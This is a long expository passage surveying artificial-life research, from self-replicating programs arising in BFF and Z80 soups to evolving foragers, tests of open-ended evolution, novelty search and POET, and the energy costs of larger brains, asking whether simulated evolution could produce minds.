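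In all three of these systems, people supplied reproduction. Ray and the Avida team wrote the first self-copying programs, and Sims's software did the copying for his creatures. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, started with random code instead. They filled a "soup" with random programs of 64 bytes each, in a very small language called BFF. Its instructions move two pointers along a tape, raise or lower a byte by one, copy a byte from one pointer to the other, and repeat a passage. Most byte values do nothing. The computer then repeats four steps:

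1. Pick two programs at random.
2. Join them into one tape of 128 bytes.
3. Run the tape as a program, up to a maximum number of steps.
4. Cut the tape in half and put both halves back in the soup.

A program's instructions and data are on the same tape, so a running program can overwrite itself or its partner. If a program happens to contain a loop that copies its own bytes into its partner's half of the tape, the partner becomes a second copy, and each copy can do the same to its next partner.

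Self-copying programs took over the soup in about 40 per cent of runs, although nothing scored or rewarded them. They could arise even without background mutation, because the programs changed one another. In Nautilus, Agüera y Arcas describes an early run in which imperfect copying began almost immediately, copying of the whole tape took over after about 6 million interactions, and the number of operations per interaction rose from a few to thousands.

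Self-copying programs also arose in the machine code of the Z80, a microprocessor from the 1970s. They did not arise in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, although they are possible there. A world's basic rules can therefore permit reproduction and still make it too rare to arise by chance.

The 2024 team argued that interaction between programs was an effective way of finding replicators. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), including two members of that team, tested this explanation in *BFF* using a new replicator detector. Previously, researchers noticed replicators only once they had taken over, when the soup became easy to compress. The new detector runs a program against random partners for several rounds and checks whether most of its bytes survive in the copies. It can catch the first replicator even if that program dies out without spreading.

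The team compared the ordinary soup with methods that simply generate random programs, with no interaction at all.

| Where the programs come from | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Programs running on one another, as in the BFF soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, with frequencies taken from a soup just before a takeover | 1.7 million |
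| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

Adding 64 helps because it makes it easier to place the two pointers exactly one program length apart, as a copying loop requires. With that change, random generation needs about 53 times fewer programs than the soup does.

The comparison depends on how the bytes are chosen. When every byte value is equally likely, the soup beats fresh random programs by a factor of about six, and it beats a slower process, in which random mutations gradually alter existing programs, by a factor of 40 or more. So interaction helps compared with a blind search, but making instructions more common helps much more and takes very little ingenuity. Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction in BFF is not an unusually powerful way of searching.

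Replicators still need interaction to spread. When the team limited the soup's ability to build longer strings from copied fragments, replicators still appeared but could not take over. Random search found the first replicators because a working copying loop can be only a few bytes long. The odds of finding a program this way fall steeply with each additional byte that must be correct, so the result gives no reason to expect random search to produce anything as elaborate as a mind.

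### Copying and calculating in 32 bytes

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) tested whether programs that arose from noise could learn to do anything besides copy themselves. They filled 32 grids with a total of 524,288 random Z80 programs, each 32 bytes long. Each grid, or niche, had its own polynomial for the programs to calculate, such as x² + 3x. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so a program has to multiply by repeated addition or something equivalent.

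In each round the computer gives a program three values of x between 0 and 15. If any answer is wrong, the program has a 0.3 chance of being the one to start an interaction. If all three are right, the chance is

p = 1 − 0.3 × k/512

where k is the average number of steps it took. A program that needs 128 steps gets 1 − 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.925, about three times the chance of one that fails. The interaction is only an opportunity, though. To leave offspring, the program has to copy itself over its partner using its own 32 bytes.

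Copying and calculating evolved together within a million rounds. The first successful replicators moved two bytes at a time, using a long chain of instructions that left no room in the program for anything else. As they spread, the number of solved polynomials fell. Later, programs evolved to use LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies an entire block of memory. This left most of the 32 bytes free, and the number of solved polynomials rose again. Programs also switched to LDIR when there were no polynomials to solve, because the compact replicators withstood mutation better, but the switch took longer. With LDIR and similar instructions removed, programs evolved a loop that copied one byte at a time, but they did so consistently only when there were polynomials to solve.

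Because of the deduction for running time, programs evolved to halt once they had an answer. One of the processor's registers held x during a test and zero during an interaction. A minority of programs used this difference to halt early during tests and go on to copy themselves during interactions.

As in Avida, programs evolved to solve hard problems only when they could build on solutions to easier ones. In 5 per cent of pairings the partner could come from any niche, so code that worked on one polynomial sometimes reached a population working on another. When the niches were completely separate, programs solved only first-degree polynomials. Runs that gave the entire population a single polynomial did little better. They had 32 times as many programs on each task but solved at most 15 of the simplest polynomials, and partial credit for nearly correct answers made no significant difference.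 A sequence based on the routes by which solutions had actually spread worked markedly better on quadratic and cubic polynomials than one ordered from easy to hard.

Cicala and colleagues also tried a version in which the system copied the programs. These programs solved more of the harder polynomials, presumably because they could use all 32 bytes for calculation and inherited their solutions intact. Someone who mainly wanted capable programs would therefore do better to build reproduction in, though evolving it from scratch is interesting for the study of life's origins.

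### Programs that stop stealing

Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026), in *Tapes Together Strong*, gave similar programs a limited supply of energy. Each of the 16,384 programs received 24 units per round and used one unit for every instruction. Paired programs ran at the same time, and the one with more energy ran faster. For example, a program with 60 units whose partner had 20 had a 75 per cent chance of executing the next instruction. A program could also take energy from its partner with a STEAL instruction, but a fifth of that energy was lost.

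If copying uses 11 units and a theft takes 10, two programs that do not steal each gain 13 units in the round. When a thief meets an honest partner, the thief gains 21 and the partner gains 3. Two thieves gain 11 each. A program therefore gains more by stealing whatever its partner does, but two thieves do worse than two honest programs. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and in the standard theory thieves should win when partners meet at random and have no memory.

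In the experiments, stealing fell to low levels even under those conditions. Theft drained a pair's energy, and a program with too little energy might not finish copying itself. Programs that did not steal built up reserves over several rounds, ran faster and could overwrite a thief before it finished. Some thieves remained. In a series of runs with an easier version of STEAL, their average share was between 7.5 and 31 per cent, depending on how much they took at a time.

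Jha and colleagues suspected that the timing of reproduction mattered, and tested this in a simpler model. With the same payoffs, thieves took over when energy after an encounter determined who reproduced, and honest programs took over when energy before the encounter did. When timing could evolve too, honest programs won unless mutual theft created energy, and even then they kept a substantial share.

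Location also mattered when energy was unevenly distributed. Populations in which programs interacted with random partners collapsed into simple, low-energy programs, while those in which programs interacted only with neighbours kept more energy and more complex code. In another version, programs could earn energy alone, by adding a constant to their input, or jointly, by adding their input to their partner's. They came to favour the joint sum, although a program could earn more by switching to the solo sum after its partner had solved the joint one.

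"Cooperation" here means only that a program does not steal energy. Such a program still reproduces by erasing its partner, so the term overstates some of the results. However, the experiments do show a social behaviour evolving from random bytes without a rule that directly rewards it.

### Sixty thousand foragers

The programs in these soups have no bodies and very little to perceive. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a world more like an animal's, in the tradition of Polyworld, a simulation from the 1990s. Its agents live on a grid with land and water, and have to collect water, energy and biomass, the material that bodies are made of. An agent with enough of all three can produce a single offspring, whose neural network is a copy of its parent's with small random changes to the weights. There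 is no score, reward or training. An agent can rest, turn, step forward, eat, attack or reproduce.

Each network has between 10,000 and 25,000 parameters and no memory, so an agent's action depends only on chance and what it senses at that moment. All agents sense their own state and the resources in their own cell. Depending on the experiment, some also have a compass or can see the 7 × 7 patch of cells around them. The worlds ranged from 64 × 64 cells with 128 initial agents to 1024 × 1024 cells with 32,768, and the largest populations exceeded 60,000. Runs lasted up to two million steps, and the biggest took 10 to 14 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip.

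The most revealing experiments simulated a beach. Agents that started on land soon died of thirst, while those in the water multiplied. Some of them wandered ashore, failed to find their way back and died, leaving their biomass on land. Total biomass never changes, so the amount in the water slowly fell as it built up on land. In one run without compasses on a 256 × 256 grid, nearly all the biomass was on land after 125,000 steps, and the last agent died around step 185,000.

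When agents in the same world had a compass, some began walking inland at about 150,000 steps, eating and returning to the water. By 200,000 steps they had cleared the beach, and the population survived to the end of the run. Bejjani and colleagues call this "mining" and count it whenever the loose biomass on land falls by at least 10 per cent from its peak. Mining need not involve a plan, since an agent would behave this way if it went one way when it had plenty of water and the other way when it had little. Its sensors measure both its direction and its water level.

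The team ran each condition four times:

| World size, in cells | Mining, with compass | Extinct, with compass | Mining, no compass | Extinct, no compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 512 × 512 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 1024 × 1024 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

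Because four runs per condition is few, the team added 192 more at two of the sizes. In a statistical model of these runs, populations in 512 × 512 worlds died out at about 4 per cent of the rate in 128 × 128 worlds, and mining evolved at six times the rate. A compass reduced the extinction rate to about 3 per cent of the rate without one and made mining evolve about 35 times as fast.

Mining evolved more reliably in large worlds than in collections of small worlds with the same total area and number of agents. When the team divided these totals in different ways, mining evolved in all four runs at 512 × 512 and in 15 of 16 at 256 × 256, but it was unreliable in the 64 runs at 128 × 128, where many populations died out. A large world holds a bigger population, which is harder to wipe out and produces more mutations, and a locally successful variant takes longer to replace all the others.

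World size also affected which brains could evolve. In 256 × 256 worlds, populations with the smallest network, about 8,000 parameters, all went extinct, as did half of those with a larger network of about 78,000. Both kinds survived and mined consistently in 512 × 512 worlds. If this holds generally, evolving larger brains will require larger worlds as well as more computing for each brain, but the evidence covers only two world sizes and tiny networks.

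The terrain mattered too. Agents with a compass mined in all four runs on an island and on an isthmus, where walking straight east or west always leads to water. Around a lake, where no such rule works, they mined in only two of four runs, and in the other two the population died out.

To study vision, the researchers used a world that was all ocean and allowed agents to kill one another. In the largest version, sighted populations averaged about 63,000 agents and blind ones about 23,000. Moving made up 29 per cent of sighted agents' actions, against 43 per cent for blind agents, and eating made up 50 per cent against 39. Sighted agents attacked less often but killed 0.73 agents per attack, against 0.24 for blind agents. In 128 × 128 worlds, the populations were closer, at about 1,100 sighted agents against 850 blind ones. Blind agents there killed slightly more per attack, perhaps because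 they sometimes crowded together and one attack can hit several victims. Seeing 9 × 9 cells was no better than seeing 7 × 7, which makes sense for agents that cannot remember what they have seen.

### How capable are the most capable agents?

The best of these foragers can find food a few cells away, kill a neighbour, and travel inland and back by compass. The foragers cannot learn during their lifetimes, because their weights never change and they have no memory, whereas a honeybee can remember where it found flowers and fly back to them. The most advanced of the self-copying Z80 programs, which evolved in a version of the experiment with 64 niches, can calculate polynomials up to the sixth degree but can do nothing else of note.

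Evolution that selects networks by an explicit score has produced larger ones. In 2017 Felipe Such and colleagues used a simple genetic algorithm to evolve networks with more than four million weights to play Atari video games. On some games, these networks matched those trained by the leading methods of the time. Each network played only the game it had evolved on. Systems in which language models propose the changes have achieved far more, but those models have already learned from human writing.

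Aaron Walsman, who led the Harvard study, hopes that bigger worlds will produce behaviour like that of an octopus or a bird. He says "we don't know yet" whether this would take an enormous world or only a small, well-designed one (John, 2026, *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?*).

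## Why do evolving virtual worlds stop producing anything new?

After parasites and hyperparasites appeared, each run of Tierra eventually reached a state in which new mutations made no difference to survival. Taylor finds that virtual worlds generally follow the same course, with a burst of activity followed by a nearly stable state and no further qualitative changes. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to evolve a mind, because our ancestors kept changing for billions of years before they had brains like ours.

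Evolution in a virtual world can stall in two ways. A world without a goal, such as Tierra, can run out of new forms that help organisms survive or reproduce. A search with a goal, such as breeding robots scored by how close they get to an exit, can get stuck on a poor solution because every small change to it lowers the score.

### How to measure novelty

Mutation never stops producing new genomes, so a world can appear to be innovating long after its evolution has stalled. *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) proposed a test for lasting innovations, based on the assumption that a useful innovation tends to stay in the population. The test uses statistics that Bedau and Packard had been developing since the early 1990s.

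The researcher first decides what to track, such as genes, whole genomes or species. If it is genes, each gene's activity is the number of time steps in which it has existed so far. Suppose gene A exists at all of the first six steps, gene B only at the first three, gene C from the third onwards and gene D only at the sixth. At step three, the activities are 3 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C, a total of 7. At step six, they are 6 for A, 4 for C and 1 for D, a total of 11. B is no longer counted because it has disappeared.

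The test also requires a continuing supply of new genes that prove useful, because the total can rise without them. If evolution stopped at step six and A, C and D stayed, the total would still go up by three at every step.

Genes can also last by luck, so Bedau and colleagues ran a "shadow" beside the artificial world they tested. Births and deaths happen in the shadow whenever they happen in the real population, but the computer picks at random which individuals reproduce and which die. Alastair Channon, a computer scientist, objected that such a shadow gradually drifts away from the population it should mirror. His revised test, in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, resets the shadow to match the real population after every snapshot. At the next snapshot, a gene gains a point if only the real population has it, loses a point if only the shadow has it, and keeps the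 same score if both have it.

With a snapshot at every step, the three surviving genes might score as follows:

| Gene | Snapshots with the gene in the real population | Of these, snapshots without it in the shadow | Adjusted activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

C and D each gained a point when they first appeared, because the same mutation had not occurred in the shadow. C has since survived as well under random selection as under real selection, so there is no sign that it is useful. Real selection kept A, which random selection often lost.

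Channon's threshold for usefulness is the most negative adjusted activity in the whole run, without its minus sign. If that value is −2, a gene has to score more than 2, and only A does. A gene counts as new only once, at the snapshot when it passes the threshold. If A reaches 3 at the fifth snapshot, when only A and C are present, the new activity at that snapshot is 3 divided by the two genes present, or 1.5. At the sixth snapshot it is zero, because A has already been counted.

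To pass, a world must keep showing positive new activity, and both its total and its median adjusted activity must grow without apparent limit. Channon uses the median because a single gene that lasted forever would push up the mean.

The fossil record of families of organisms passed the original test. Echo, John Holland's simulated world of agents that fight, trade and mate, did not. Adam Stout and Lee Spector later tried to fool the revised test with populations that drifted at random, had a fixed goal, or had a goal that changed at regular intervals. None passed, as Channon recounts in *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution*.

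### The world that passed

Channon's world, Geb, is a grid of 20 × 20 squares whose opposite edges join up. Each square holds at most one agent. An agent has a neural network of at most 20 neurons, which grows according to rules in the agent's genome. The network's only inputs are the outputs of nearby agents' networks. An agent can mate with the agent in front of it, kill that agent, turn either way or move forward. Geb has no food and no score, so selection comes entirely from what the agents do to one another.

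In every run, the first species to take over turned in tight circles while trying to fight and mate at the same time. Its members used one another's signals to keep moving. Their offspring usually appeared safely on the far side of the agent the parent was about to kill. "Rebels" then evolved that could turn to face a member of this species and hold their direction while attacking it. After that, Channon could rarely work out what the agents were doing, but changes in the rates of killing and mating suggested that new species kept appearing.

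Channon's *Passing the ALife test* first reported that Geb passed Bedau and Packard's test, and Channon later applied the revised version. Of 20 runs, 15 gave the expected result. Three populations effectively died out, and two stagnated when the only remaining species stopped reproducing. Channon attributes such failures to the small population, which was capped at 400.

Few other worlds have come close. In *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, de Pinho and Sinapayen (2026) applied the procedure to Sinapayen's Tree of Life Simulation, in which agents eat one another and inherit traits such as speed, lifespan and the ability to detect certain prey. They ran it 20 times for two million steps. The unadjusted total seemed to grow without limit in eight runs, but no run passed after they subtracted the shadow. New activity was almost always zero, and the adjusted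 totals fell below zero. They judged the curves by eye and counted only genes, so they leave open whether the world might pass if individuals or species were counted instead.

### Why a pass does not settle the matter

Geb's success did not convince everyone. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) write in *Open-endedness* that anyone watching these worlds could see they still fell far short of nature. Creatures learned to chase one another or grow faster, but did little else that was obviously interesting. Stanley and his colleagues suspect that open-endedness is partly subjective. Gears on a bicycle, for example, are impressive only in a world with hills that somebody wants to climb.

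The test also depends on what the researcher decides to count. At a 2015 workshop in York, David Ackley argued that it therefore misses the most important events in evolution, in which individuals combine into a new kind of individual, as single cells did when they formed the first animals (Taylor, Bedau and colleagues, *Open-Ended Evolution*). *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking*, a 2025 paper on an artificial-life system, goes further, arguing that truly open-ended behaviour will move outside any measure defined in advance.

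*Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) defends the test as the best available but notes that it ignores whether new traits build on earlier ones. This matters for evolving a mind, because a world that forever replaced one simple trick with another would get no closer to intelligence. Even endless adaptation can be trivial. For example, if longer bit strings always do better, they can keep adapting just by getting longer.

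Geb's pass is therefore evidence that selection can keep favouring new genes in a closed artificial world. It gives little information about how capable the agents became, and Channon calls the difficulty of understanding their behaviour a significant weakness.

### Taylor's diagnosis

Taylor thinks evolving virtual worlds stall largely because of how people have designed them. He thinks reproduction, mutation and selection are not enough if the world offers evolution few possibilities.

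One reason is that organisms have a fixed set of actions and senses. Polyworld's agents can move, turn, eat, mate, attack, light up and focus their vision. Evolution can improve the brain that chooses among these actions, but it cannot add new ones. In nature, body parts have many properties, and selection can make use of one that previously didn't matter. Taylor imagines an organ that evolved to produce movement but also happens to respond to light, and so could become a rudimentary eye. A simulated muscle usually has only the properties its programmer gave it.

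Body plans are fixed too. A program in Tierra has one processor and cannot evolve to have several unless the programmer provides for this. Most virtual organisms also cannot evolve a new way of building a body from a genome. On Earth, some of the greatest evolutionary changes altered the basic structure of organisms, as when single-celled life gave rise to multicellular life.

In most virtual worlds, the environment is an inert space that holds the organisms and perhaps some food. Sims's creatures lived in a simulated physical world, and Taylor thinks their graceful movements owed as much to its physics as to their evolved controllers. Gravity and water drag acted on every creature all the time. In Tierra, by contrast, nothing happens to a piece of memory until some program acts on it.

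Populations have also been small. When Taylor wrote, most worlds held a few hundred or a few thousand organisms, and the largest Avida populations had about 12,000. Surveys of wild species suggest that a typical species needs around 5,000 individuals to survive long term, and a food chain needs far more prey than predators. Taylor warns that these figures may not apply to software.

Taylor's last complaint is that virtual organisms have too few ways to affect one another. Besides the missing food chains, he notes that they build nothing like a beaver's dam, which changes the living conditions of many species for generations. Without such effects, one design is the best, and evolution stops when it reaches that design.

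This list is persuasive, but it comes from comparing systems that differ in many ways at once. It does not show which fault matters most, or whether correcting all of them would be enough.

### Would a bigger world be enough?

A simpler explanation is that researchers have not run large enough worlds for long enough. Nathaniel Virgo defended a version of this view at the York workshop, suggesting that open-endedness might depend on the fitness landscape (how fitness varies across all possible designs) and might not require coevolution or changing surroundings. A suitable landscape would contain many different solutions, connected by small steps, with the better ones tending to be more complex. Achieving open-endedness might take only larger search spaces, less trivial fitness functions, bigger populations, weaker selection and more computer time.

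*Practical Steps Toward Indefinite Scalability* (2020) also holds that a shortage of computing power partly limits artificial life. It cites Channon's later work on Geb, one of the few direct tests of this idea. In *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb*, Channon varied the width of the world from 10 to 80 squares and the maximum size of a brain from 20 to 160 neurons, with 20 runs for each combination. He measured complexity as the largest number of different genes that helped to build any one agent's brain.

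Raising only one of the limits soon stopped increasing complexity. When Channon raised both, complexity kept growing, but only logarithmically, with each doubling adding about 1.9 genes. The most complex agents in the largest worlds used about 16 genes.

Channon later calculated what would happen if this trend continued while both limits grew a millionfold, which is about 20 doublings. At about 1.9 more genes per doubling, the most complex agent would use 53 genes, up from 16, in a world with room for 6.4 quadrillion agents. For comparison, a roundworm, a mouse and a human each have about 20,000 protein-coding genes.

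A gene in Geb is not equivalent to a gene in a mouse, and nobody knows whether the trend would hold so far beyond the four sizes Channon tried. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that these worlds lack only scale. The Harvard foragers did better in larger worlds, but their behaviour remained simple. Scale seems to help evolution reach more of what a world's design allows, but the design still determines how quickly the gains run out.

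### Soros and Stanley's conditions

Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley tried to say what a design needs. In *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution* (2014), they propose four conditions:

1. Individuals must meet some minimal criterion before they can reproduce, and meeting it must not be trivial.
2. New individuals must create new opportunities for meeting the criterion.
3. Individuals must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world.
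4. There must be no limit in principle to how large and complex individuals can become.

Unlike a score, a minimal criterion does not rank those that pass. An animal that raises two young passes whether it nests in a burrow or a treetop, so both ways of life can continue. A score would tend to eliminate one of them.

Soros and Stanley built a world called Chromaria to study these conditions. Its coloured creatures are born in the centre and must find a suitable place to plant themselves before they can reproduce. At first, only the world's colourful borders offer such places. Planted creatures become part of the scenery and create places where others can settle, which is how Chromaria meets the second condition.

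Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016) found in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* that the strictness of the minimal criterion affects how the population diverges. They warn that designers can easily overlook this when the criterion is implicit. In Tierra, for example, nobody wrote down how hard it should be for a program to copy itself.

The conditions help explain why some well-known experiments stalled. Avida's EQU experiment rewarded nine functions, and performing them did not create new ones to reward, so a program that performed all nine had no further function to gain from. But Soros and Stanley propose the conditions as necessary, not sufficient, so a world could meet all four and still produce nothing that resembles intelligence.

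### Hash Chemistry

Hiroki Sayama's Hash Chemistry concentrates on the fourth condition. It gives evolution more possible forms by letting entities combine. For example, 1,000 types of particle can form 500,500 different pairs and more than 167 million different groups of three, even when order is ignored. Sayama calls this expansion a "cardinality leap".

Hash Chemistry scores each group with a hash function, because no programmer could write a sensible scoring rule for groups of every size. A hash function turns any input into an arbitrary-looking number and always gives the same number for the same input. Groups with higher scores tend to replace those with lower ones, and however large a group is, some larger group might score higher.

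*Hash Chemistry* (Horiguchi and Sayama, 2026) reviews several versions of a simulation. The original placed particles in a continuous space, but it was slow and growth was somewhat limited. A version without space was fast, and its groups kept adapting and growing, but the population had little diversity. The first grid version produced no meaningful adaptation. The latest version treats each connected patch of occupied cells as an individual, and it combines continued growth with diversity and spatial interactions.

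Horiguchi and Sayama then changed how patches compete in this version. They ran 60 combinations of settings, 30 times each, on a grid of 100 × 100 cells. Larger patches evolved when patches could compete only with others nearby. They also made a patch's score sometimes depend on its opponent, so that it could lose to a rival it would otherwise have beaten. The greatest variety evolved when about 40 per cent of contests worked this way. When all contests did, patches stayed small and simple.

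Hash Chemistry shows that a very simple world can avoid running out of forms. But "complexity" here mostly means size, and a high hash score does not correspond to any ability, so a patch of 50 cells can't do anything that a patch of five can't. For minds to evolve, the growing space of forms would also have to contain useful designs that evolution could reach in small steps, as Virgo proposes.

### Can mathematics say which worlds are open-ended?

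No real computer can produce literally endless novelty. *The Effects of Interaction Functions Between Two Cellular Automata* (2020) explains that a finite grid world has a limited number of states, so if its rules are fixed and deterministic, it must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat everything that followed.

This limit has little practical importance, because virtual worlds stall long before they reach it. A world with only 100 bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, about 10³⁰. At a billion steps per second, it could run for 40 trillion years before it had to repeat a state.

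*Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues, 2025) reports a proof that open-ended evolution requires undecidability in idealised worlds with infinitely many states. A question is undecidable if no single algorithm always gives the correct yes-or-no answer. The best-known example is whether a given program will ever stop, which is called the halting problem.

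The proof, which Santiago Hernández-Orozco and colleagues published in 2018, is roughly as follows. Suppose an algorithm could always tell when the world would next contain an adapted organism. One short program could then simulate the world and pick out the first such organism, the hundredth or the millionth. The proof's complexity measures only measure structure that no short program of this kind can produce, so by those measures the organisms could not keep becoming more complex. If the organisms in a world do keep becoming more complex, then no algorithm can always predict adaptation there.

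The proof assumes that the world has infinitely many possible states, that it never returns to an earlier state, and that each state contains all the information needed to compute the next. It also depends on particular definitions of adaptation and complexity. Real computers have finite memory, so the theorem does not strictly apply to any world that people can run.

Even for idealised worlds, the theorem only establishes that undecidability is required, and any general-purpose programming language with unlimited memory meets that requirement. The theorem does not show which undecidable worlds will evolve something interesting, or how long they will take. It does suggest that nobody should expect a general method for predicting what an open-ended world will produce.

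### When the goal gets in the way

A programmer can avoid some of these difficulties by setting a goal. But a search guided by a goal can stall even when a good solution exists and the computer has plenty of time.

In their 2011 paper *Abandoning Objectives*, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley showed that selecting for progress towards a goal can stop evolution from reaching it. A small neural network steered a simulated robot through a maze, using sensors for the distance to the walls and the direction of the goal. The obvious way to score a robot is by how close it is to the goal when time runs out. In the harder of their two mazes, several dead ends came close to the goal, while the correct route first led away from it. Selection therefore favoured robots that drove into a dead end and stayed there. A robot that had started along the correct route scored worse and left no offspring. Researchers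 call such a goal deceptive, because apparent progress leads away from success.

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal. It scores each robot by the average distance from where it finished to the nearest finishing points of others in the population and selected earlier robots. If the score uses the three nearest points, a robot whose neighbours finished 1, 2 and 3 units away scores 2. A robot that reached an unexplored corner, with neighbours 10, 12 and 14 units away, scores 12 and is more likely to reproduce.

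Each method had 40 runs in the hard maze, with up to 250,000 robots evaluated in each run:

| How the computer chose parents | Runs that solved the maze |
|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 3 of 40 |
| At random | 4 of 40 |
| Novelty | 39 of 40 |

Selecting for closeness to the goal was thus no better than choosing parents at random. It did work in the easier maze, but took about 56,000 evaluations on average, compared with about 18,000 for novelty search.

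Novelty search differs from random search because it keeps a record of what robots have already done. Once robots have crashed into all the nearby walls, a robot has to steer better to finish anywhere new. Stanley and colleagues also report that novelty search produced significantly better two-legged walkers on average than a search that rewarded walking.

But a maze is a small, closed space, and a robot that keeps finding new places in it will eventually find the exit. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could be novel by wandering off into empty space, and novelty search seldom solved the maze. The programmer also has to decide which differences in behaviour count as new. A robot's final position is a reasonable choice in a maze. No one knows of an equally good measure for creatures that might evolve to reason, and most of the new things such creatures could do would be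 useless.

### POET and its limits

Another way around deception is to let the tasks evolve as well. Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley did this in 2019 with POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer. Its agents are two-legged walkers, and its tasks are obstacle courses with stumps, gaps, steps and rough ground. POET starts with one easy course and one agent, and then repeats three operations:

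1. It makes altered copies of courses whose agents are doing well. It keeps a new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the existing agents, and prefers courses unlike earlier ones.
2. It improves each agent on its own course, by trying many slightly altered copies of the agent's network and moving its weights towards those of the better copies.
3. It tries agents on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, the visitor's network replaces the resident's.

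The third operation lets a lineage escape from a poor solution by practising elsewhere. In one case, an agent on flat ground had learned to shuffle without standing up properly. A copy of it moved to a course with stumps, where it had to stand up to get over them. When the copy returned to the flat course, it walked upright and outperformed the shuffler. Further training on flat ground might never have corrected the gait, because the shuffle already worked fairly well.

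POET produced and solved courses that the same training method could not solve from scratch. For the hardest courses, training on gradually harder versions of the target course also failed. The useful practice courses were often ones that nobody would have chosen as preparation for the final course.

POET did level off, however. In a 2020 follow-up, Wang and colleagues counted the courses that were new when POET created them and that some agent later solved. For the original system, this count rose and then flattened. Its courses could vary in only five features: the height of the stumps, the width of the gaps, the height and number of the steps, and the roughness of the ground. Once POET had explored the solvable combinations, it could create little that was new.

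The team then replaced the five settings with small evolving networks that could generate ground of almost any shape. They also began counting a course as new if the existing agents ranked in a different order on it. With these changes, the count was still rising when the runs ended after 60,000 rounds. But every new course was still a stretch of ground to cross, and the walkers kept the same legs and sensors throughout. Walkers in such a world can become very good at crossing difficult ground, but they will never face a problem that requires language or arithmetic.

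## Would continued evolution favour greater intelligence?

A virtual world could avoid every kind of stall and still never produce a mind, because novelty, complexity and intelligence are different things. Something is novel if it has not appeared before. In a simulation of birds whose songs change a little in each generation, new songs could keep appearing forever without any bird becoming more intelligent. Complexity depends on how many parts something has and how they work together. A parasite that lives in three hosts in turn needs complicated chemistry but not reasoning. Intelligence is, roughly, the ability to achieve goals in many kinds of situation, including unfamiliar ones. It probably requires a lot of complexity, but a brain can be complex without being any use to the animal that has it.

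Continued evolution can therefore produce a superintelligence only if selection keeps favouring more intelligent individuals. Selection does so only while extra intelligence leads to a net increase in offspring.

### What a better brain costs

Suppose a creature gathers 100 units of energy in its life and needs 80 to stay alive. It spends the other 20 on offspring, at 10 units each, so it has two. A mutation that enlarges its brain raises its food intake by 3 per cent, to 103, and its energy needs by 5 per cent, to 84. That leaves 19 units, or 1.9 offspring on average. Selection therefore removes the mutation, even though it makes creatures better at finding food. If one creature in a hundred has the mutation at the start, fewer than one in a thousand will have it after 50 generations.

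Now suppose the food is hidden, so that a good memory helps more, and the same mutation raises intake by 8 per cent. The mutants have 108 − 84 = 24 units left and average 2.4 offspring. After 50 generations, about 99 per cent of the population will have the larger brain.

The result also depends on how close the creatures live to starvation. If they needed only 40 units to stay alive, the original mutation would leave 103 − 42 = 61 units instead of 60, and selection would slightly favour it. The mutation would break even if they needed 60 units to stay alive.

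Brains also take time to develop. If half of the young die each year, a creature whose brain takes an extra year to mature is half as likely to live long enough to breed, so it has to leave twice as many offspring as its rivals to keep up.

A short life also leaves little time to use what one has learned. For example, if berries come in two colours, one of them poisonous, a learner might choose at random for its first four meals and correctly after that. In a life of ten meals, it would make eight good choices on average. A creature born with the right preference would make ten, so instinct is better if the colours never change. If the poisonous colour is random in each generation, a fixed preference averages only five good choices, and learning is better. But if lives last only four meals in that case, both strategies average two, and the learner has spent resources on a brain that did not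 improve its choices.

Biologists disagree about how changing conditions affect brain size. According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, large brains evolved because they help animals cope with change. According to the expensive brain hypothesis, larger brains can evolve only if animals take in more energy or use less of it elsewhere. *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke, 2025) tested both hypotheses on simulated foragers. The foragers had to eat food of some colours and avoid poison of others, in rounds of 100 steps with one to four seasons. Each forager practised for 1,000 rounds before the researchers scored it, and its offspring did not inherit what it had learned. In half of the experiments, larger neural networks used more energy, so a forager whose network had doubled from its original size needed one extra food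 item per round.

When larger networks used no extra energy, networks grew regardless of the number of seasons. When larger networks used more energy, smaller networks evolved, and they gathered about as much food as the larger ones. The smallest evolved in the world with four seasons, where food was hardest to get. Heesom-Green and colleagues conclude that this supports the expensive brain hypothesis. However, each season had its own pair of colours, and no colour switched from food to poison. More seasons only meant more colours to learn. This is a mild form of change, so it is a weak test of whether large brains help with the unexpected.

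### Passive and driven trends

Life on Earth began with simple organisms, and some of their descendants are very complex, but this could have happened without selection favouring complexity. In 1970 the biologist John Maynard Smith pointed out that life had to start near the lower limit of complexity, so random change from there could lead only upwards.

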